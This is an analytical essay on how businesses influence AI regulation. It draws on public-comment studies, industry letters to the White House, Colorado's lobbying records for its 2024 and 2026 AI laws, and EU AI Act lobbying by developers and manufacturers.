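Companies usually know more about their AI systems than regulators do, which could give them influence over the rules. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for companies gaining control over regulators' decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in comments to US federal agencies.

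Tran and colleagues collected comments from 40 dockets at 10 agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. Each of these dockets concerned AI and led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. They started with 13,698 comments and removed those under two pages, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical copies from letter-writing campaigns. This left 2,664 comments. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a test on documents they had marked by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citing sentences, links and references.

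A simple count of citations would be misleading, because long comments cite more than short ones, some dockets invite more technical answers, and some organisations comment many times. Tran and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of typical length, after allowing for differences between dockets and between organisations. The estimate for businesses is about four. The last column below applies the study's ratios to that figure.

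| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

In comments of equal length, every other kind of organisation cited more than businesses did. The differences among the four groups that cited most are too small to be reliable.

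In their comments, businesses mainly cited websites, a broad category that includes everything from news articles to company blog posts. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited roughly as much research as businesses, but more than twice as many government documents and more than three times as many legal sources.

Tran and colleagues see a division of labour, with companies submitting comments that rely on informal sources while their associations make the legal case. This is plausible, since members can share the cost of an association's lawyers, and a company is better placed to describe its own products. But the study doesn't match associations with their members. Associations may simply employ more lawyers than the average commenting company, without anyone having planned to split the work.

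About half of the comments from businesses cited the business's own work, a rate that did not differ reliably from that of other groups. Across all groups, 38 commenters, 5% of the total, made 55% of the self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure comes from just 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study.

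Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators with information. Their results count against one version of this idea, in which companies overwhelm an agency with references, but they don't rule out others. Comparing comments of equal length leaves out the total amount that each group submits, and businesses filed 709 of the comments, more than any other group. Counting citations also misses evidence that has no source to cite, such as a company's internal test results or its own estimate of what a rule would cost, which may sway a regulator more. Tran and colleagues also acknowledge that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional hearings.

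The study also criticises AI companies for demanding "evidence-based policymaking" while citing little evidence themselves. Its data can't support this criticism, because the business category covers companies of every kind. If banks and retailers cited little evidence and AI developers cited a lot, the average could still be this low.

### Who responds, and what they leave out

The mix of respondents varies greatly between consultations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three consultations on AI. Companies and business associations sent 30% of the 447 submissions that Australia published in its 2023 consultation on responsible AI, but only 12% of the 326 that the US government received in 2024 about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 responses came from academics and 18 from the private sector, a category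 that also covered unions. None of the three governments publicised its consultation widely, so most people who answered probably followed the subject already.

When the public responds in large numbers, one issue can dominate. According to IFP, individuals sent about 93% of the responses on the AI Action Plan, and around 95% of those individuals' responses concerned copyright. Some were form letters. Tran and colleagues reproduce two that are almost identical, except that one writer is an artist in the animation industry and the other owns a small business serving entertainment companies. Comment campaigns are common in American rulemaking. *Public Pressure*, a study of comments on federal policies, found that 100 organisations mobilised over 80% of them, and that most of these organisations lobbied in public interest coalitions. The number of comments on each side therefore reflects who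 ran a campaign more than what the public thinks.

Companies that stay silent are harder to study. Tallberg and colleagues could not tell how well their respondents represented all organisations with a stake in AI, because no list of them exists. A small manufacturer that uses one AI tool has little reason to spend a week on a questionnaire. Companies that answer probably expect AI rules to affect them more than most, or have staff whose job is to answer consultations. If so, submissions may overstate how firmly the average business holds any view on AI.

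Companies that do respond have reason to write something different from what they would say in a private meeting. Customers, employees and journalists can read a submission, so it is risky to oppose safety or fairness outright. Tallberg and colleagues note that business leaders have repeatedly called for AI regulation in public while companies have lobbied the EU to lighten it. These positions can be consistent, since a company may want some rules but not the ones proposed. But someone who read only the public statements would miss the requests for lighter regulation.

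Businesses may also write submissions with a court in mind. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes a large gap between individuals, who tend to send mass comments with little new information, and organised interests, whose enormous comments appear aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. A lawyer has reason to raise every objection that might succeed, even ones the client hardly cares about, so the length of an argument is a poor guide to its importance to the company.

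### Do comments change rules?

American agencies have to consider comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones. Levin (2025) explains that courts long treated this duty as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court described it about a decade ago as a separate procedural duty. An agency can meet the duty by explaining why it disagrees.

Researchers disagree about how much influence comments have. According to a review by Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later research by Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors, who had more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love is more sceptical. His 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued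 between 2017 and 2023 found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to make their rules easier to defend in court.

Both findings could be right. Even if only a third of cited comments come with a change, businesses could still be getting most of the changes. A count of changes also doesn't measure how much each one matters. An agency might refuse ten requests from an industry and grant an eleventh that exempts most companies in that industry.

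Other research suggests that agencies grant small requests more often than large ones. *When Will They Listen?* finds that agencies writing rules with a large economic impact made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the request was substantive. This may favour businesses and trade associations that have the staff to propose exact wording, as three associations did for Colorado's earlier AI law.

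Legal expertise seems to help too. In a random sample of 182 rulemakings, *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* finds that community groups from affected areas and tribal governments were among the least likely to get the substantive changes they sought. Change was more likely when public interest law organisations raised environmental justice concerns. These organisations may choose cases they expect to win, so their involvement might not be the cause. If their involvement is the cause, trade associations that cite a lot of law may get more from a consultation than their members would alone.

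Most of this research covers proposed rules, but much of the consultation on AI has been about general plans. An agency that only asks for information has no draft to revise, so it is hard to tell whether comments influenced it. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that the Australian, Colombian or American governments had responded to the comments they received.

*AI in every home*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, makes a rough comparison between the AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, and comments from 755 organisations. According to IAPP, the plan took up common requests for AI education, more electricity and data centres, and cooperation between government and companies. It left out three other common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. It also gave a high priority to fighting "woke AI", which few of the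 organisations had mentioned.

IAPP describes the plan as reflecting many of the comments from industry, but the administration had committed to removing barriers to AI before it asked for comments. It might have written much the same plan if no company had replied. Colorado's AI rules offer a better test of influence, because researchers can compare the first and revised drafts with the specific changes each business requested.

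## Why do most firms that use AI resist broad rules on it?

A company that uses AI benefits from cheap software, pays to comply with any new law, and may be liable for mistakes in a tool someone else built. American companies that use AI therefore have good reason to resist broad AI laws, and most of their trade associations do, though few ask for no rules at all. The associations mostly want to keep the laws their members already follow, often in a looser form, and some want stricter rules for the companies that sell them AI.

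### What industries told the White House

In September 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI. A bank that thought AI rules were too weak had little reason to reply, and one with mixed views would mostly have listed the rules it disliked. The replies are therefore better evidence of which rules each industry wants removed than of how much regulation it would accept.

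At least three bank associations replied, including the Consumer Bankers Association (2025). The American Bankers Association pointed out that banks must already follow extensive compliance rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). But it also asked Congress for comprehensive legislation on managing AI risk, with "strong preemption of state requirements", according to FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law*.

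Federal guidance from 2011 covers "model risk", the danger that a bank will rely on a faulty formula or program. The Bank Policy Institute argued that this guidance suits modern AI badly and delays tools for detecting fraud, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. A newer document, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and AI agents. Monitaur argues that this gap leaves banks exposed, but it has a commercial interest because it sells software for governing AI.

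The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants to loosen the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, objects that this requirement limits the use of complex models whose outputs are hard to interpret. The Chamber proposes an "explainability safe harbor" for lenders that use such models under internal controls, and maintains that these lenders would still meet the Act's transparency requirements. But vaguer reasons would make it harder for applicants to discover a lender's mistakes, such as using the wrong income figure.

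Hospitals made a similar case for existing law. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025) lists six areas, including privacy and discrimination, where federal rules or standards already apply to AI, and warns that separate AI frameworks could duplicate them. The association wants Congress to let HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, fully override state privacy laws. It argues that differing state requirements raise hospitals' costs and make it harder to share the data that AI tools depend on.

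The Chamber's main complaint is about state laws. Richards counts more than 1,100 state bills in 2025 and argues that differing laws hurt small businesses most, because they must spend scarce money on lawyers. The count overstates the burden, since businesses don't have to comply with a bill until it passes. The Chamber also doesn't speak only for firms that use AI. Its technology centre wrote the letter, and several requests, such as faster Defense Department approval of cloud software, would mainly help companies that sell AI.

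The Chamber demands national rules for everything except insurance, which states have traditionally regulated. Richards writes that states should keep regulating it, without federal preemption. Banks, which answer to federal supervisors, want federal rules to override state ones. Each industry apparently prefers to keep the regulator it knows.

Retailers' views are easier to find in Colorado's lobbying records. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) shows that the Colorado Retail Council registered as "monitoring" the state's 2024 AI bill and "amending" a 2025 bill meant to revise it, but neither entry gives a reason.

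| Industry | Main request | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | A federal AI law that overrides state rules | Banks already follow extensive rules | FindKnowDo; ABA Banking Journal |
| Hospitals | Existing health law, with one national privacy standard | Overlapping duties raise costs and hinder data sharing | American Hospital Association |
| Insurers (via the Chamber) | Continued state regulation of insurance | Consistency | Richards |
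| Retailers | Changes to Colorado's 2025 bill | None recorded | FastDemocracy |
| Manufacturers (via the Chamber) | An end to rules that assume paper drug guides or a human driver | The rules are outdated | Richards |
| Employers (via the Chamber) | Liability for AI discrimination only where there was intent | Statistical gaps can have harmless causes | Richards |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | One national approach that overrides state AI laws | Small firms can't afford to follow many laws | Richards |

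Some of these requests have little to do with AI. The hospital association describes stronger HIPAA preemption as a long-standing recommendation, and the Chamber asked in its letter for electronic delivery of the leaflets that come with medicines. AI gave both associations a new argument for changes they would probably have wanted anyway.

### Four requests that sound alike

All of this combines four requests that would have different effects, though it can sound like plain opposition to AI regulation. Suppose a bank in Denver turns down a mortgage applicant because an AI model gave her a low score.

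Without a new law, the bank owes her what it owed applicants before AI, including specific reasons for the refusal. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a think tank, argues that laws that don't mention any technology already cover most harms from AI.

Relying on existing sector law gives regulators more to do. Banking supervisors could apply old rules strictly to new models, or publish guidance on how to explain a score. But the same associations want to loosen the laws they propose to rely on. The Chamber asks agencies to examine how current law already governs AI, but also wants the safe harbor from the credit law. If it got both and no new law followed, the applicant could have less protection than before lenders used AI.

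A company's support for "a national standard" is hard to interpret until someone has written the standard. A weak federal law that cancelled Colorado's would take rights away from applicants in Colorado, while a strict one would give new rights to applicants in states that have no AI law.

Moving duties to the developer mainly changes which company has to do the work. The company that built a bank's scoring model would have to test it for bias and take responsibility for its flaws, and the bank would have less to do. A deployer that asks for this may support quite strict rules, but it will clash with AI companies.

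### The deployer's incentives

Much of the cost of complying with an AI law is fixed. A firm has to pay for legal review and paperwork whether its software makes a thousand decisions a year or a million. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that smaller firms cannot easily absorb such costs, which keeps them out of markets.

Suppose, for example, that an AI tool saves a lender $5 on each application, and a new law adds $100,000 a year in fixed costs. A bank with 200,000 applications a year saves $1 million, so it keeps the tool. A credit union with 10,000 applications a year saves only $50,000, so it would lose money by keeping the tool. In general, a tool is worth keeping only if the number of decisions multiplied by the saving on each one exceeds the fixed cost of compliance plus the expected cost of penalties and lawsuits.

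The American letters show little sign that large banks welcome a law like this, even though it would hurt their smaller rivals more. Perhaps this is because a large bank also makes more decisions that could go wrong.

Firms that use AI find liability harder to control than paperwork. Federal rules already bar hospitals that receive federal money from using AI tools that discriminate. But the hospital association complains that many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to find. A hospital could break the rule by using a tool with a flaw it had no practical way to detect. It can ask the developer to accept the risk in a contract, although a small clinic probably has much less bargaining power than a national hospital chain.

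There is a good case for putting some duties on deployers anyway. A bank chooses the scoring tool, decides how much weight to give the score and sees who gets a loan. It can compare approval rates for different groups of applicants without inspecting the model itself, while the developer may never see those results.

The letters alone can't prove that these incentives explain deployers' positions, because a general dislike of regulation would lead to many of the same requests. A better test is how deployers react when a law puts more of the burden on someone else. Colorado's repeated rewrites of its AI law make that test possible.

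### Colorado's 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the state's first law on high-stakes AI decisions, imposed duties on both developers and deployers. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and had to give deployers information about their systems. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact, notify the people affected, and let them correct data and appeal. The law gave individuals no right to sue, but many businesses feared that lawyers would find a way to sue anyway.

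The law's definition of discrimination, which caused a lasting dispute, covered any "unlawful differential treatment or impact". A firm could therefore be responsible for a tool that disadvantaged older applicants even if nobody intended it. The Chamber argues that discrimination claims about AI should require proof of intent and proof that the model used information about the protected trait. Otherwise, it warns, firms will avoid useful data for fear of claims over harmless statistical gaps. Governor Jared Polis raised a similar objection when he signed the law. But American employment law has long allowed some claims over unintended effects, so the idea was less new than the Chamber suggests. A model can also disadvantage a group through a stand-in for the trait, such as a postcode, and the Chamber's test would make those cases very hard to win.

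Richards also cites a forecast by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, that the law would reduce employment by up to 40,000 jobs and output by nearly $7 billion. The law never took effect, so nobody can compare the forecast with what happened.

Lobbyists' filings on the bill, republished by FastDemocracy, cover about 89 clients once duplicates are merged. The table uses each client's last position and treats a client with two positions at once as mixed. Two state agencies recorded no position.

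| Clients | Support | Amend | Oppose | Monitoring or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and lenders (3) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurers (14) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Hospitals (5) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Retail, delivery and airlines (5) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Chambers and general business groups (10) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Unions (5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All clients (89) | 1 | 41 | 10 | 35 |

Consumer Reports was the bill's only supporter. The ten opponents were six business groups, two technology associations, a rail union and a lobbying firm listed as its own client. No bank, hospital, insurer, retailer or AI developer was opposed in the end. Chambers of commerce may have opposed the bill more firmly because they have many small members, for whom fixed costs matter most. Alternatively, large companies may have let the chambers oppose it while staying on good terms with the sponsors and negotiating the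 wording.

Several insurers moved from "amending" to "monitoring" in early May 2024, around the time a House committee changed the bill. The insurers may have been satisfied with the changes, or they may have accepted that the bill would pass.

The Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, probably opposed the bill because it thought the bill too weak, while the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce thought it too strict. The federation testified against the bill on the same panel as the chamber at the committee's hearing on May 4, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). But it later signed the Public interest coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, which praised the law's broad coverage and its notices to consumers.

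### Two years of delay

Polis signed the law with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before its February 2026 effective date. The first attempt to revise it, in spring 2025, drew little support. Cigna, a health insurer, was the only client to register in support. Banks, retailers, United Airlines and most hospitals wanted amendments, and the Colorado Technology Association opposed the bill. Registered positions can reveal little. The Denver Metro Chamber registered as "amending" but testified in opposition, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). The committee voted five to two to shelve the bill, on its sponsor's motion.

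A special session in August 2025 came closer to testing deployers' incentives. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had led the push for the original law, proposed to reduce it to the rights to know when an algorithm is involved in an important decision, to get an explanation, and to correct wrong data. EPIC, a privacy group, describes the bill as the result of negotiations between unions and public interest groups on one side and schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses on the other. The committee's amended version would have shifted more of the burden onto AI developers, according to LexisNexis' *Possible Changes Coming to CO AI Law & More* (2025).

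The deal collapsed. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* describes four competing bills, more than 150 lobbyists and late-night negotiations, after which legislators agreed only to postpone the law to June 30, 2026. Kiowa County Press reports that Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the original law, blamed large technology companies for refusing to negotiate. Oduro's *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025) attributes the delay to lobbying by both business and technology groups. GoWest's *Colorado Special Session Adjourns After Six Days*, written for credit unions, says every side accepted the delay reluctantly.

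These accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome. Still, it is hard to explain why hospitals and banks negotiated a bill with unions if they simply disliked all regulation. They seem to have been willing to accept some duties if the law required less of them and more of developers.

### The 2026 replacement

In 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the Justice Department intervened on its side on April 24, as LawFuel reports. The department argued that provisions meant to promote diversity violated the constitutional right to equal protection by treating people differently because of their characteristics. Three days later, a judge put enforcement on hold. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The House had passed it by 57 votes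 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1.

Colorado's new law removes the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It still requires firms to disclose their use of AI and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A deployer must tell people before it uses AI in an important decision. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain it within 30 days and must tell them how to ask for a human review.

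Under Colorado's new AI law, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), developers have to describe their tool's intended uses, known limits and types of training data. If a tool causes discrimination, the developer and deployer share liability according to fault, but the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. These terms address both of the deployer's main worries by cutting fixed costs and stopping a hospital from bearing all the liability for a developer's mistake.

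Many organisations changed sides. The table combines lobbyists' filings for 2024 and 2025 with positions on the 2026 bill. Those positions come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), except for the northern Colorado business alliance's, which comes from the Fort Collins Chamber's *NCLA End of Session Update* (2026).

| Organisation | 2024 bill | 2025 bill | 2026 bill |
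|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Hospital Association | Amend | Amend | Support |
| Colorado Technology Association | Amend | Oppose | Support |
| Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Amend | Amend | Amend |
| Northern Colorado Legislative Alliance | Oppose | Not listed | Support |
| ACLU of Colorado | Amend | Not listed | Support |
| Consumer Reports | Support | Monitor | Amend |

Nobody testified against the 2026 bill in its first Senate committee. Consumer Reports, the only registered supporter of the 2024 bill, now wanted changes. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, supported the new bill, but EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that the bill removed many important safety and testing requirements. With the old law due to take effect in weeks and a court case under way, some supporters may have preferred a weaker law to none.

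Deployers share credit for the result with others who pushed in roughly the same direction. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) points to criticism from the federal government and the governor, and technology companies had also lobbied for changes.

The argument has since moved to the state's detailed rules. The new law applies when an AI tool "materially influences" a decision, and in August 2026 the attorney general's office asked for views on a low and a high threshold for material influence. Under a low threshold, the law might cover a tool that only sorts job applications. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, argues that the October draft presumes material influence too readily and goes beyond the law's text.

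Until 2030, firms get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. Crenshaw wants "repeated" to mean systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. A firm that made the same mistake with several applicants would then have a better chance of avoiding a penalty. The Chamber has already won a much narrower law and is still trying to reduce the cost of complying with it.

### When deployers want more rules

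Hospitals want limits on how insurers use AI. They often need an insurer's approval, known as prior authorisation, before giving certain treatments, and insurers increasingly use software to help decide. The American Hospital Association asks for an independent review by a qualified clinician before an insurer refuses all or part of a request, whether or not AI recommended the refusal. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans within the public programme for older Americans, already bar insurers from denying care on the basis of AI alone.

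The association's evidence is suggestive. It reports that insurers eventually pay 70% of the claims they first deny, but that figure includes denials made without AI. It also cites an American Medical Association survey in which 62% of doctors thought insurers' AI was increasing denials of necessary care, but doctors lose money and time when insurers deny claims. A Senate investigation is stronger evidence. It found large increases in denials at some insurers and linked them partly to automated tools. Hospitals would gain financially from the rule, but patients could also benefit.

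Hospitals also want binding rules for their suppliers. Health data breaches affected 27 million people in 2020 and 259 million in 2024, and the association reports that most came from hacks of organisations other than hospitals, including software providers. It wants AI vendors that handle patient data to meet the same privacy and security standards as hospitals. Yet in the same letter, it asks the government to make proposed cybersecurity requirements for hospitals voluntary. It argues that hospitals should not be treated as if they were to blame for crimes against them, but a hacked software company could make the same argument.

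The association is more cautious on testing. It wants developers to keep checking their tools after hospitals start using them and supports standards for this, but it describes those standards as voluntary and asks officials to limit the work for users.

Banks are a different kind of exception. They complain that they are at a disadvantage to their non-bank competitors, and the Bank Policy Institute wants comparable treatment for both. The government could achieve that by relaxing the rules for banks or by tightening them for their competitors.

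## What did European industry want from the EU AI Act?

Most European companies that lobbied on the AI Act wanted it to apply later and to cover less of what they do, but they disagreed about which parts to cut. AI developers wanted few duties on their models, while manufacturers wanted to comply with one product-safety law instead of two. By summer 2026, machinery makers had won most of what they asked for, but the duties on AI models remained in force.

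The Act gives different duties to three groups. Providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. Providers of "high-risk" systems have the heaviest duties. These systems include AI for listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI safety components in products that already need an outside safety check. Their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and assess the system before selling it. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and putting a competent person in charge. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a hiring tool becomes a high-risk provider itself,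 so any duty removed from the model's maker could pass to its customers.

### Duties on the model or on its users

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose AI because it regulated only high-risk uses. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed some. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, Schyns (2023) used freedom of information requests to trace how American developers reacted. Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, and the report's commentary is partisan, but much of its evidence comes from the companies' own documents.

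In a paper dated July 11, 2022, Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems are not high-risk in themselves, and that some of the Act's requirements would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. It also complained that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to the providers of these systems. That autumn Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, and said the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. Under both companies' approach, a firm that adapted a model for a high-risk task would have to make sure the result complied.

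The developers reasonably argued that a model's maker can't assess every use in advance, since the same model can draft emails and rank job applicants. But a small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't inspect the training data, and may be unable to fix a bias it finds. Cost is also a reason to put some duties on the maker. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expect one or a few companies to supply the leading models to firms across the economy. A single test by the supplier could then replace thousands by its customers.

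Smaller European technology firms were divided. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents many of them, wanted duties on model providers so that its members wouldn't carry the whole burden. The heads of the German AI Association, the German Startups Association and France Digitale signed a letter opposing the model rules that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023.

About 150 people signed that letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, including the heads of Siemens, Renault, Carrefour and Danone, as well as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The signatories accepted safety testing and labels on AI-generated content, but wanted the law to state only broad principles and leave the details to an expert body. They warned that both the companies developing these systems and those "implementing" them would face disproportionate costs and liability. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's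 *Byte by byte* (2023), three people started the letter: Airbus's chairman, René Obermann; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia; and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was a founding adviser to the AI developer Mistral.

American developers were meanwhile sending governments detailed amendments. In September 2023 Google proposed regulating only the most capable models, and only when companies used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts, and both companies opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent a 134-page table that set its own wording for dozens of articles beside the three EU institutions' drafts. Few small companies or campaign groups could afford to produce such a document.

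In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had hopes for their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Negotiators from the Parliament walked out of one meeting over the issue. The final deal in December kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, with more for the most capable. A few weeks earlier, Corporate Europe Observatory had written that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing such requirements, which turned out to be too pessimistic. Developers did avoid having their models classed as high-risk by default, which the Parliament's lead negotiators had suggested in March 2023.

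### Meetings and money

Technology companies had far more access to officials than their critics did. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84, civil society had 12 and researchers had one. Google alone had ten. Members of the European Parliament recorded 277 meetings on AI that year up to October 12, and 185 of those (67%) were with industry, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022.

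These counts depend on what officials chose to publish and on keyword searches of meeting titles. They also group carmakers with Google as "industry", although the most frequent visitors to senior Commission officials were all large technology companies. Access also does not guarantee results, since industry had seven times as many Commission meetings as civil society and the duties on models still passed.

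Spending figures come from the lobbying budgets companies declare in the EU's Transparency Register. Corporate Europe Observatory put the digital industry's total at €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. A later count reached €151 million, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure*. These totals cover lobbying on every digital law, including privacy and competition, so they don't measure spending on the AI Act alone. There is no comparable total for manufacturers, whose budgets also cover trade, energy and other issues.

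### From lighter rules to later ones

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties were to start in stages, with those for general-purpose models in August 2025, high-risk uses such as hiring in August 2026, and AI in regulated products in August 2027. Companies were counting on harmonised standards, technical specifications that a product can follow to be presumed to comply with the Act. The standards were late, and companies began to ask for more time.

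In a July 2025 letter, European chief executives asked for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46 signatories, but the version published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the letter, lists 58. About 15 come from established businesses outside technology, including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the bank BNP Paribas, the insurer Axa, the oil company TotalEnergies and the sugar producer Südzucker. Most of the others lead technology companies, start-ups or their associations, so the letter is weaker evidence about European industry as a whole than its best-known names suggest.

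The executives argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened "the ability of all industries to deploy AI" at a competitive scale. The Commission refused to pause the rules. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying on July 4, "there is no grace period, there is no pause". Five days later, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to oppose any delay, according to *Open letter* (2025), published by EDRi, a digital rights network that signed it. The duties on general-purpose models began in August as planned.

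In a joint interview that July, the chief executives of Siemens and SAP, Germany's largest business-software company, called for a revision of the Act, not just a delay. Roland Busch of Siemens had refused to support a letter asking for a delay because it didn't go far enough, according to Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025). Alphabet and Meta had signed that letter, so it seems to have been a different one from the EU AI Champions Initiative's, whose 58 signatories include neither company.

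Busch was at least as unhappy with the EU's Data Act, which governs access to the data that connected products generate, and called it "toxic" for digital business models. In a position paper, Siemens (2026) says the Data Act makes it harder for manufacturers to develop AI for machinery, robots and railways. Siemens also wanted to exempt industrial software from rules that make it easier for customers to switch providers. The exemption would protect Siemens as a software seller, but its customers might well prefer to keep the rules. Neither company fits neatly into the category of firms that only use AI, since both also sell it.

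### What a sector exemption does

Manufacturers had a narrower complaint about Annex I of the AI Act, which lists the EU's product-safety laws in two sections. If a product falls under a law in Section A, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly, on top of that law. If it falls under a law in Section B, almost none of the AI Act applies directly, and the EU instead writes similar AI requirements into the product law over time. Cars and aircraft have been in Section B from the start, while machinery, medical devices, toys and lifts began in Section A.

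By a sector exemption, people usually mean moving a product to Section B. The move changes which law contains the requirements, and often when they start, but it isn't supposed to abolish them. It covers only AI in the product, so a machinery maker that screens job applicants with AI still has to follow the AI Act's rules on hiring.

A forklift truck, for example, may have an AI system that spots people and applies the brake. Its maker already has to show that the truck is safe under EU machinery law. With machinery in Section A, the maker would also have had to meet the AI Act's requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight and quality management. An exemption lets the maker deal with one set of rules, and with the inspectors and standards committees it already knows. American banks and insurers had similar reasons for wanting to keep their existing regulators.

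In *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement welcoming the exemption for machinery, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimates that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in its first year by avoiding duplicate assessments. This is an upper limit from an interested party, and the Act already let manufacturers include its risk and quality checks in their existing procedures. Some of the money would have paid for testing the AI itself, which machinery makers will still have to do once machinery law contains equivalent requirements.

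The case against exemptions is that similar risks could fall under different rules. Germany's TÜV Association, whose members test and certify products, warned of a regulatory vacuum and a new patchwork of rules, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. Its members could earn money from assessments under the AI Act, but the concern is fair. An AI system that detects people might work in much the same way in a forklift and in a lift, yet have to meet different standards in each.

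### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" in two parts, one on AI and one on data and privacy law. An omnibus is a single EU law that amends several others. The AI part would have delayed the high-risk rules until standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies, welcomed this as meeting a long-standing demand from start-ups.

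Manufacturers were less satisfied. On February 16, 2026, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE published *AI Act delay is not enough*, which urged legislators to pass the delay quickly and deal with the substance separately. The association feared that rushing the substance would lock in problems for makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software. Its members include American technology companies as well as manufacturers such as Siemens, so its statements do not represent manufacturers alone.

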